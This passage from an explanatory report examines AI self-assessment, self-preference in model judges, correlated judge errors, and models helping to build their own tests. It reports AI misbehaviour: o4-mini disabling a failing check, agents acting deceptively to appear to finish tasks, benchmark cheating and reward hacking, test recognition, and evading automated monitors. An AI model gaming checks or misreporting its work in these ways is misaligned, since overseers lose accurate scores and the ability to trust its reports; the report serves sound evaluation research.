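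Correlations also don't measure the overall level of performance, which is what a claim to beat experts is about. Self-reports of that level tend to favour the model. Asking the model about itself raised its forecasts on the capability test and lowered them by about 15 percentage points on tests where a high rate is harmful.

### Training models to assess themselves

If models lack self-knowledge, developers might train it in. But training changes the model, so it may learn an accurate description of abilities it no longer has. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*. They had small open models, of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, choose before answering whether to solve a question or hand it to a stronger system. They measured which questions each model could solve by having it try each one five times, both before and after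 training.

Two of the models, tested on 722 Python problems without this training, chose to solve practically every one. They passed 56% and 68%.

Models trained only to reproduce the correct label, "solve" or "delegate", kept on average 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded each correct choice, left performance intact. It also changed which questions the models could solve no more than chance would explain. After training, 4.5% of questions switched between solvable and unsolvable, compared with the 5.4% expected from chance variation between repeated measurements. In mathematics, reinforcement learning raised the smallest model's score for choosing correctly from 0.53 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect.

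A model can look almost perfectly calibrated overall and still misjudge which questions it can solve. One model that Yang and colleagues trained by imitation chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics questions and could solve 81.8%, but only 79.0% of its choices were right. Choosing "solve" every time would have been right more often. The version trained by reinforcement learning made the right choice 87.8% of the time.

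The trained models also learned something specifically about themselves. Yang and colleagues compared each model's choices on the Python problems with its own pass rates and with those of an unrelated model. The choices correlated with the model's own pass rates at 0.22 to 0.32 after controlling for the unrelated model's, and at 0.04 to 0.09 the other way round. The effect is modest, but it is more than Blandfort and Pawar found when they fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour. Those models improved only on the kind of prediction they were trained on, and the training changed the behaviour they were predicting.

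*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports a similar gain from rewarding a small agent when its stated confidence matched the outcome. The agent got better at predicting which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. A scheduling model with that skill could warn a hospital about weeks that are difficult to schedule, but it couldn't detect whether its draft for a given week was one of its bad ones.

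A cheaper approach is to ask models about more than their confidence. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks, then rate seven things on a ten-point scale, including confidence, effort, ability, understanding and some more emotional matters such as pleasantness. Effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did, and the best single rating beat confidence by 7 to 10 points of AUROC on average. That margin is somewhat inflated because the researchers identified the best rating after seeing the results.

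The researchers also tested ratings that models made before answering, by letting them decline hard questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28.2% right when it had to answer every question. When it first considered effort, ability and confidence together, it got 41.5% of the questions it chose to answer right. Gemini 3.0 Flash improved only from 52.4% to 53.2%, because it seldom declined. Failures were harder to predict on tasks that need several steps of reasoning than on recall tasks. Planning a hospital's week mostly requires multi-step reasoning.

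### Where the self-description comes from

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a shared picture of AI assistants from text about them. Developers collect most of this text before the new model exists, so it describes earlier systems. It also contains a lot about people.

Models' statements about their identity fit this explanation. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that four reasoning models nearly always named the right model family but never their actual model name, though their developers may have trained them to answer that way. *STEMMA* (2026) found that when prompts designed to confuse models made them claim the wrong maker, most of them named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. These companies appear constantly in writing about chatbots.

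Models' estimates of their own working time show more clearly that they borrow from descriptions of people. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) found that models overestimated how long their tasks would take by a factor of four to seven, often estimating minutes for work that took seconds. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) found the same tendency in current systems, including Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. People, by contrast, usually underestimate how long their tasks will take.

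Old training text doesn't explain overconfidence, however, because a model that described itself as its predecessors were should underrate its abilities, and these forecasts of success are too high. *Mirage of Mastery* (2025) suggests instead that models draw confidence from solutions they have memorised. In more than 45% of cases, the models it tested changed their judgement of whether they could do a task after it was altered slightly. A cleaner test of the old-text explanation would compare forecasts on tasks that models have long been able to do with forecasts on tasks they have only recently mastered, but none of these studies made that comparison.

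Developers also teach models how to talk about themselves. A model first learns from a huge body of general text (pretraining), and developers then train it to behave as an assistant (post-training). *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) counted phrases in both kinds of text. "As an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile, a pretraining collection of 383 billion tokens, and hardly ever in a second one, but it is thousands of times more common in two post-training collections. These counts show where the phrasing comes from, but not that the claims made in it are false. Blandfort and Pawar come closer to showing that. In their test of harmful propensities, questions about any named model in the first person almost always produced denials, while questions about AI agents in general still drew informative answers.

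Models also keep no memory of their training or of earlier jobs unless someone supplies a record. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long a finished task had taken. When they removed the clues about time from the transcript, the typical error grew fivefold for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.5-fold for GPT-6 Astra. Blandfort and Pawar found that a record of a model's past results helped another model predict its behaviour at least as much as it helped the model itself. Given the same record, models predicted their own behaviour with a correlation of 0.19, and an outside model predicted it with a correlation of 0.28. So a model that helped to debug another model's training run has no special knowledge of that run in a later conversation unless somebody gives it the logs.

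### Evidence of introspection

Some research suggests that models have access to their own internal states that outsiders lack. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets a sensible standard for such claims: a model must describe itself better than another model could from the same external information.

Several experiments meet that standard or come near it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one by Binder and colleagues, who trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Its predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers helped to predict their later behaviour more than explanations written by models from other families did. For *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language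 Models* (2026), researchers inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model's processing and checked whether the model's reports about itself changed accordingly. They concluded that models have a limited form of introspection, strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models they tested.

Other results are negative. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes work by Song and colleagues in which models were no better at judging their own sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random their output is) than at judging other models'. Even when models report accurately, they may not be observing their own decisions. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses models that researchers fine-tuned to have arbitrary preferences, which the models could then report fairly well. The fine-tuning may have stored a fact about the preference, which the model later looks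 up.

Only some of this work is about predicting whether a model will answer correctly. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that one large model, Qwen2.5-72B, was better than another, Llama3-70B, at predicting which questions Llama would answer correctly. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) looked for self-knowledge that such comparisons might miss. Models succeed and fail on mostly the same questions, so one model can predict another's success well from its own difficulties. They therefore looked at questions that one model got right and another got wrong, and trained simple classifiers to predict success from each model's internal activity. On factual questions, the classifiers predicted a model's success about 5% better from its own activity than from another model's. In mathematics, using the model's own activity gave no advantage. The models were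 small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, although a 32-billion-parameter model showed the same overall trends.

This pattern makes sense if a model can introspect on what is already present inside it. It either has or hasn't stored a fact before it answers, but whether it will find a proof depends on steps it hasn't taken yet. Blandfort and Pawar make a related point about how often a model behaves in a certain way, which no single pass through the network represents. The success of a hospital timetable is even harder to know through introspection, because it depends partly on surgeons and patients.

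Better introspection would therefore do little to establish whether a model plans better than experts. That also depends on how well the experts plan, which a model can't learn by examining itself.

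## Do models judge their own and similar models' work fairly?

Researchers can check whether a model grades its own finished work fairly by having others grade that work too. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own output higher than it deserves. A high self-score doesn't prove self-preference, because the work may deserve that score.

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the raw scores wrongly suggest that a model slightly favoured itself. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time, while Llama, judging the same pairs, preferred Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time. But a panel of three other models preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so by the panel's standard Qwen slightly underrated itself.

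### Separating quality from favouritism

Chen and colleagues treat the panel's verdicts as the gold standard. In their model, a judge prefers its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where δ is how much better the answer really is, b is the judge's bias, and σ converts any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would prefer it with probability σ(δ). The average difference between the two probabilities measures self-preference. In practice, this is the judge's win rate according to itself minus its win rate according to the panel. The result depends on the panel's quality, and the panel agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons.

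Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used people as the reference instead. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained annotators scored every answer on six qualities, such as completeness and factual accuracy. The nine models then scored the answers too. The researchers fitted a regression that, in simplified form, is:

judge's score = judge's general leniency + slope × human score + bonus for own answers + bonus for its family's answers

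GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers a bonus. Two older Claude models gave themselves almost none, and Llama 3 8B marked itself down, largely on faithfulness to source texts. Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models in their own families (related models from the same developer), while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, and the self-bonuses were small. But they were comparable to a difference of 0.02 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they could decide which of the two scores higher.

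Errors in the human scores can look like self-preference in this design. If annotators miss part of what makes a strong model's answers better, the regression includes that part in the bonus.

### Eight medical judges

A third approach keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers from best to worst without knowing which model wrote which. To measure bias, the researchers subtracted the rank each model gave its own answer from the average rank the other seven gave it. Since all the judges rank the same text, writing well doesn't by itself make a model look biased.

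All eight judges favoured their own answers, placing them on average 1.22 positions higher than the outside judges did. In 200 simulated consultations with patients, the average gap was between 0.53 and 0.62 positions, depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw. Including some additional checks, the study covers 13,760 judgements. The table shows why a judge's win rate for itself is a poor measure of its bias.

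| Judge (five of the eight) | Share of rival answers it ranked below its own | Positions above the outside judges' average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 2.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 2.94 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 0.32 |

Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked its own answer first. This was mostly justified, since the eight judges together also ranked it first by a wide margin. The Qwen models ranked their own answers near the bottom, but higher than the other judges did.

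The figure of 1.22 slightly overstates the favouritism, because a judge that moves its own answer up pushes the other seven down. The ranks an answer gets from other judges are therefore slightly worse than they should be. The win rates for all eight judges imply that they placed their own answers at position 3.4 on average. Judges that ignored authorship would average 4.5, so the lift is closer to 1.07 positions.

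A bigger limitation is that physicians have not finished their blind review of the answers. The study therefore shows that models rate their own answers differently than other models do, but not which ratings are more accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol may give its answers credit for something that physicians would also credit and that the other models overlook.

### How much of the bias is guesswork?

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) that most of the self-preference found in earlier studies came from guessing. Those studies measured how often a judge picks its own answer when that answer is worse. A judge that can't tell the two answers apart will pick its own half the time, even without any favouritism. Judges are especially likely to be guessing on these questions because they failed to answer them well themselves.

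The researchers therefore ran each comparison twice. The judge compared its own inferior answer with a better one, then another model's inferior answer with the same better one. Only the difference between the two results counts as self-preference. When they repeated four earlier studies this way, with 37,448 comparisons, 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared on average, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The remaining self-preference was sometimes large. On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own wrong answers with a probability of 54%, and 20 percentage points of that remained after the control, though on only 20 problems.

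This control also undermines Chen and colleagues' conclusion that larger models judge themselves more fairly. They based it partly on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny model that overrated itself by 41.7 points against a much stronger one. Roytburg and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-0.5B votes for its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time and for other models' inferior answers just as often, so it is effectively choosing at random. The self-preference that remains after the control tends to be in larger models.

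Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, similarly found that several judges that could reliably pick the better of two clearly unequal answers still favoured their own when the quality was about equal. They tested 20 models on pairs of near-equal answers, which two reference models had scored within a quarter of a point of each other, out of ten.

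Guesswork can't explain the medical result in the same way. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would put its own at position 4.5 on average. That could make the Qwen models look biased, because the panel ranked their answers near the bottom. But the panel put GPT-5.6 Sol's answers at 4.3, so random ranking would barely have moved them and can't explain a rise of 2.94 positions.

The two studies also tested different judges and differ in what they count as self-bias. Roytburg and colleagues tested mostly older models, such as GPT-3.5 and the Llama 3 series. When their substitute answer came from a model in the judge's family, subtracting it also removed any preference for that family's style. In the medical study, that preference would count as part of a judge's bias towards itself.

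### Style and authorship labels

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison. The study gave ten models a list of 200 ready-made story ingredients, each a one-sentence description of an event, character, setting or style. Each model picked the 20 it judged would make the best story, and repeated this 30 times. The models then scored all the selections blind on a seven-point scale.

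Seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher scores than other models' selections. But Kimi K2.6, which had the largest gap, had also made selections that nearly every judge scored highly. The researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges whose scores barely varied. The remaining self-preference was effectively zero, at 0.003 points.

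A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. But on this task, judges didn't favour selections that resembled their own. The medical answers were full prose, and other evidence suggests that prose style matters. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both competitors' answers in a single style, Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. If style is the main cause, self-preference should be weaker for a hospital timetable, which is mostly names and times, than for a research plan written in paragraphs, though none of these studies tested timetables.

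In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges who had made each selection, but half of the labels were false. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score by 0.43 points compared with attributing it to "another language model", regardless of who had made it. Six of the ten judges both raised their scores for selections labeled as their own and lowered them for selections labeled as another model's.

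The researchers repeated this experiment with 90 research proposals. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points out of ten, with similar increases for novelty and excitement, and lowered the feasibility score by about 0.1. These shifts are small, and evaluators can easily avoid them by leaving the label off.

In the medical study, naming the authors had the opposite effect, lowering the average bias on the same 200 questions from 1.24 positions to 1.15. The results may differ because Chae and colleagues told judges outright that the work was the judges' own, while Ansari and colleagues gave the name of a model. Models are often wrong about their exact names, so some judges may not have recognized the name as their own.

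### Favouring relatives

Evaluators can rule out self-preference by never letting a model grade its own work, but other models from the same family may still favour it. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Judges Matters*, using four families of open models and 9,312 judgements. In all four families, answers did better with a judge from the same family (a Qwen judge for a Qwen model, for example) than with judges from the other families, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

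The choice of comparison matters here too. With the answers held fixed, both judges favoured their own family by 7.6 points. If the researchers had instead compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families, Qwen would have seemed biased by 16 points and Yi not at all, because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. The 7.6-point result also held when the researchers adjusted for blind human verdicts on some of the pairs.

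Much of this favouritism may be a preference for familiar text. On average, judges gave tokens in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave tokens in other families' answers. Adjusting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't claim that familiarity causes the bias, because good writing could be both easier to predict and more deserving of a high score.

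In the medical study, judges ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes models judging their own answers. But if the other model in each family had been neutral, the average should have been roughly half the effect of models favouring their own answers. It was higher than that, so models in the same family probably favoured each other as well.

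If GPT-5.4 graded GPT-6 Astra on the medical test HealthBench Professional, a preference for its own model family could explain some or all of Astra's lead over the best Claude model. Physicians would have to grade a sample of the answers to find out.

### Shared mistakes

Models from different developers can resemble each other too. Developers train on much of the same public text, so a mistake that is common online can end up in all their models. Some developers also train new models on the output of existing ones (distillation), which can pass on mistakes along with skills. Similar post-training methods may also reward the same kinds of answer.

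Raw agreement is a poor measure of this resemblance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure the agreement that is left after allowing for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

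A score of 0 means two models agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would. Models score higher when they choose the same wrong answers.

In one study, nine models marked 39 models' answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for how accurate those models were. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% versus 41%).

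A judge model that would give the same wrong answer itself will mark that answer as correct whoever wrote it, so hiding the author's name and style doesn't prevent grading errors caused by shared mistakes.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which fits the idea that post-training makes models more alike. These models are old and the test was multiple-choice, but more recent studies of judging panels also find a large overlap in mistakes.

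### Why a panel is smaller than it looks

Evaluators often combine several judges in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. Shared mistakes don't cancel, so a panel is worth fewer independent judges than it contains. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula for the number of effective votes is:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.36, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.8 votes. Three studies from 2026 have applied this formula: *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli); *SynthAVE*, which is about labelling products for online shops; and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li).

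| Study | Judges | Task | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | Deciding how two sentences are logically related | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | Checking product labels | 2.6 |
| Li and colleagues | 32 | Three tests of everyday inference | 2.0 to 2.2 |

Kohli found that all nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been unrelated, we would expect this on fewer than one item.

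Li and colleagues tested 32 models from ten developers, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each test item already had labels from 100 people, who often disagreed, so the researchers could also estimate how many randomly chosen people would reproduce the spread of human opinion as accurately as the panel of models did. They found that it would take between 2.3 and 3.8 people, depending on the test. They projected that adding any number of similar models would raise this only to between 2.4 and 4.0.

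Choosing a panel's members more carefully helped more than adding judges. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two of them with individually less accurate models that made different mistakes. The best replacements raised the panels' accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and brought the panels closer to the spread of human opinion. The researchers chose and tested the panels on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new ones.

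A panel worth two or three votes is still useful, and the one in *SynthAVE* outperformed each of its members. But these results all come from short classification tasks. The correlation could be higher or lower when models judge plans, so an evaluator would have to measure it on plans whose quality is already known.

### What the remedies leave untouched

Hiding authorship is easy and prevents the label effect. It does little about favouritism based on style, since nearly all the favouritism in the medical study appeared even when the judges saw no names. Rewriting every answer in a uniform style should help more, although the rewriting model might repair or damage the plan. Hiding authorship is impossible when a model reviews a plan in the same conversation where it wrote it.

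Using judges from other developers removes self-preference and family preference, but only some of the shared error. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By the formula above, the lower correlation raises the limit from 1.9 effective votes to 2.9. Panels also need a balance of families. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of comparisons came out differently with a panel that had one judge related to a candidate than with a balanced panel.

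The same study found a problem that neither remedy addresses. Swapping the order of two answers changed the judges' verdict 55.4% of the time, mostly because the judges tended to pick whichever answer came first. Evaluators can cancel out this bias by showing every pair in both orders, but a judge that changes its verdict so often provides little information about quality.

Rubrics have had mixed success in reducing self-preference. In the medical study, the bias was 1.22 positions with a rubric and 1.26 without one, and Ansari and colleagues cite work by Pombal and colleagues in which it persisted even when judges used a checklist of yes-or-no criteria. Yang and colleagues reduced it by 31.5% on average by having judges compare answers on one quality at a time. A rubric can also help judges catch mistakes they share, if its author knows about them. A line about recovery beds would make every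 judge check the beds, but the whole panel may still miss a flaw that nobody thought to list.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues propose a statistical correction that estimates each judge's bonuses from a sample that people have also scored, then subtracts them from the judge's later scores. This can correct a model's average score, but it can't show which of the model's answers the judge overrated. Reweighting the judges' votes also can't recover the right answer on the 51 items in Kohli's study where no judge chose it.

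The correction also needs enough human scores for similar work, and a model judge can only partly reduce the number needed. The scores must be accurate as well. A system might plan better than experts in ways that the experts scoring its plans don't notice. If it judged its own plans correctly, the regression would treat their extra quality as self-preference and subtract it.

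## What changes when a model helps build its own test?

Before an evaluation can be graded, somebody has to write the tasks, decide which answers are correct and build the software that runs the test. Afterwards, somebody has to interpret the scores and publish them. Models now help with all of this, and sometimes the model that helps is the one under test. Ordinary mistakes can then give it a higher score than it deserves, even if it isn't trying to get one.

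### From the first task to the published score

Models have written test questions since at least 2023. A model can only write questions about difficulties it can identify, so its test is likely to miss the ones it overlooks. For example, if a model that schedules surgery doesn't recognize that recovery beds run short on Fridays, it won't write a test case in which the shortage matters, and its test won't reveal the oversight.

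Mistakes in the answer key can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model writes the key to a 100-question test on staffing rules and gets six answers wrong because it misapplied one rule. When it takes the test, it gets 84 of the other 94 questions right and repeats its six wrong answers. It scores 90, although only 84 of its answers are correct. Another model also gets 84 of the 94 right but applies the rule correctly, so it answers 90 questions correctly and scores 84.

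The software that runs a test, called a harness, gives the model its tools, stops it when time runs out and records the result. Differences between harnesses can affect a score more than the difference between two models. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of computer work done through typed commands, Anthropic measured OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex at 57.5% in one harness and 64.7% in OpenAI's own. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.4% in the first harness, which put it 7.9 points ahead of the lower score and 0.7 points ahead of the higher one. Anthropic's summary table showed the 0.7-point lead.

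A model that debugs this software can raise its own score by looking for bugs only in the cases it failed. Suppose it makes 100 timetables, of which 60 are sound, and buggy software fails six of the sound ones and passes four of the unsound ones. The reported score is 58. Failures attract attention, so somebody asks the model why good timetables are failing, and it correctly fixes all six cases. Nobody investigates the passes. The software now makes four mistakes instead of ten, but the score has risen to 64, which is further from the true score of 60 than 58 was. People who debug their own tests can make the same mistake.

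When a model does the grading, it introduces the favouritism and shared errors that researchers have measured in model judges. Even when an ordinary program does the grading, a model may have written that program, which will check only the rules its author included.

Models also analyse the results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, has run too many tests for its staff to read every transcript, the full record of an attempt. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how CAISI had three models read each transcript and rate their confidence that the tested model cheated. If all three accept an illegitimate shortcut, the undeserved pass stays in the score. Analysts also decide which attempts to discard as technical failures. If the tested model's faulty commands crashed the software, discarding that attempt hides a real failure.

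Finally, models help check the published report. A summary can mislead readers even if every score in it is correct, for example by leaving out a weakness that the reviewer didn't recognise as one.

### The Claude Opus 4.6 disclosure

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 with a system card, the developer's report on a new model's test results and risks. In a section on "evaluation integrity under time pressure", Anthropic wrote that "the evaluation process itself increasingly relies on our models". Its staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively, through the coding tool Claude Code, to debug the software testing that same model, and also to analyse results and fix problems when time was short.

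Anthropic itself identified the risk that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, could influence "the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities". It added that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

Anthropic did not consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6 because it thought current training practices were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. It said it was monitoring the problem and developing mitigations, but the section doesn't specify which tests the model had worked on, how many changes the model had made or who had checked them.

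The AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford called the arrangement "Wild!" and asked for independent evaluators with real authority. He credited Anthropic for publishing details that most companies would not, but argued that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight". In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Wildeford and agrees. Mowshowitz describes most of the system card as "Claude evaluating Claude" with little or no human supervision, though he considers it far better than anything Anthropic's competitors publish. He would probably have accepted the release after proper testing, but he no longer trusted Anthropic's procedures to reveal whether a future release was a mistake. He also quotes the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who did not expect Opus 4.6 to be dangerous and warned against punishing the most transparent company.

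The phrase "Claude evaluating Claude" is incomplete, because Anthropic also used human experts to probe Opus 4.6 for dangerous abilities, ran trials of how much it helped people with biology tasks, and had outside organisations test it. But the company's decision that the model could not yet replace a junior researcher relied heavily on staff impressions, including a survey of 16 employees, because the model had roughly reached the limits of the relevant benchmarks.

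### Are Anthropic's two reasons good enough?

The argument from training practices addresses deliberate tampering, and some later evidence supports it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the organisation's Frontier Risk Report, a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an AI agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

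But METR also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them, or to appear to have finished them. A model can do this without having a long-term goal, and it is a serious fault in a model that debugs tests. CAISI describes a case in which OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a program that kept failing an internal check, and the model switched off the check. If a model did that to evaluation software, the software would still produce faulty scores but would no longer show the error message.

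The weight of a negative result depends on how likely Anthropic's tests were to detect dangerous goals if the model had them. If the tests would detect such goals nine times out of ten and never raise a false alarm, finding nothing divides the odds that the model has them by ten. If the tests would detect them two times out of ten, again with no false alarms, finding nothing lowers the odds by only a fifth.

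The model's access to the test software makes the detection rate harder to estimate. Only a model with dangerous goals has a reason to weaken the tests, so they might be least reliable in the case they are meant to catch. Many of Anthropic's alignment tests, which look for such goals and related misbehaviour, were automated audits in which models did much of the work. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.6 had become better at carrying out suspicious side tasks without automated monitors detecting them.

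Some of the evidence did not depend on models grading models. Anthropic's staff examined the model's internal workings, reviewed training data and collected reports from people who had used it at work. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute ran their own tests. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of a resulting catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". But it suspected that some problem behaviours had gone undetected, and it recommended a closer look at whether the model recognised tests.

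Anthropic's conclusion about deliberate tampering was therefore reasonable, though less well supported than its wording suggests. Neither of the reasons Anthropic gave applies to accidental errors such as one-sided debugging, which are more likely and can distort a capability score just as much.

### What developers have reported since

The table of contents of the July 2026 Claude Opus 5 system card lists no section on the model's role in building its own tests. The card does describe a new kind of check, in which Anthropic gave a different model, Claude Mythos 5, a near-final draft of the alignment section and access to many of the company's internal discussion channels, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything important.

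Mythos 5 called the draft honest and often self-critical, but reported two main shortfalls. The draft didn't discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other AI agents, although internal reports suggested that Opus 5 can pass on those agents' claims without verifying them. The draft also understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. Anthropic revised the draft in response.

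As in a self-assessment, the criticisms count for more than the praise. However, comparing a draft with internal records can't reveal a mistake in the records. If faulty software had produced a wrong score, that score would probably have appeared in both the draft and the staff discussions.

OpenAI used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to diagnose that model's own test results. Later, for GPT-6 Astra, it introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. At least one check now happens before staff can give the finished model access to company code, though earlier models may have helped build that check.

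Anthropic has also published more outside testing. Its November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes a METR report on the model's capabilities. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses the report in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

### How often do people overturn a pass?

People who read transcripts of attempts scored as successful sometimes find that the model did not do the task. NIST counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators built it. This applies whether or not the model meant to break a rule, because the score is misleading either way. CAISI used AI models to search its past transcripts for such cases, and people confirmed each case that CAISI reported.

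| Test | How the models passed | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Found the answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code that suited only the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version (exploiting known flaws) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

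These figures are lower bounds, since the reviewers may have missed cases. They are also shares of all attempts, including failures, so invalid passes must make up a larger share of passes. If models had passed half of their CVE-Bench attempts, 4.8% of attempts would be 9.6% of passes. The figures also average over models with different rates. CAISI traced every case in the third row to o4-mini, which passed five of its 498 tasks this way, or 1%.

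METR's reviews have changed results much more than CAISI's. When METR stopped counting GPT-5.4's reward hacking as success, the model's estimated time horizon fell by more than half. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR also found cheating among apparently successful attempts at tasks that take people many hours. Long tasks give a model more opportunities to find a shortcut, which may explain part of the difference from CAISI's figures. The models also differ, since CAISI searched transcripts from 2025 and earlier.

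A passing test result can be misleading even if the model didn't cheat. When METR (2025) ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks, the agent's code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed manual review.

Reviewers can also be too suspicious. In March 2026 Anthropic applied a better cheating detector to Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. In the version where several agents work together, the detector flagged 11 answers. When Anthropic blocked the leaked solutions and reran those questions, the model still got eight right, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. If Anthropic had marked all 11 as wrong, it would have understated what the model could do.

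### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it from how it behaves in real use. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 reasoned openly about whether it was in training or a test about as often as its predecessor did. According to the passage Mowshowitz quotes, this had a "moderate effect" on its behaviour, mainly on its willingness to cooperate with harmful requests. Anthropic did not think this was hiding important problems. Mowshowitz replied that a model that had become good at fooling its testers would produce the same reassuring results.

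Opus 5 voiced such suspicions less often than recent Claude models, and Anthropic doesn't know why. The decline is hard to interpret because Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity also found cases where Opus 5 was aware of a grader but didn't mention it. OpenAI acknowledges that test recognition limits what its alignment evaluations of GPT-6 Astra can show.

A model that helps build a test could recognise it later if records of the work end up in its training data. It wouldn't otherwise remember the test, because models keep no memory between conversations. Anthropic tries to keep its alignment tests separate from the tools, prompts and scenarios it uses in training. This matters for capability claims because a model might check its timetables more carefully than usual in what looks like an exam. Evaluators could look for this by comparing test scores with results from routine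 use.

### Separating the builder from the system under test

The simplest protection is to use tasks that the model has never seen. After GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public security benchmark, OpenAI worried that material from the test had leaked into training, so it built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. A hospital could do the same by testing a model on weeks of operations that take place after its training ended. People should choose those weeks, so that the model can't leave out the kinds it overlooks.

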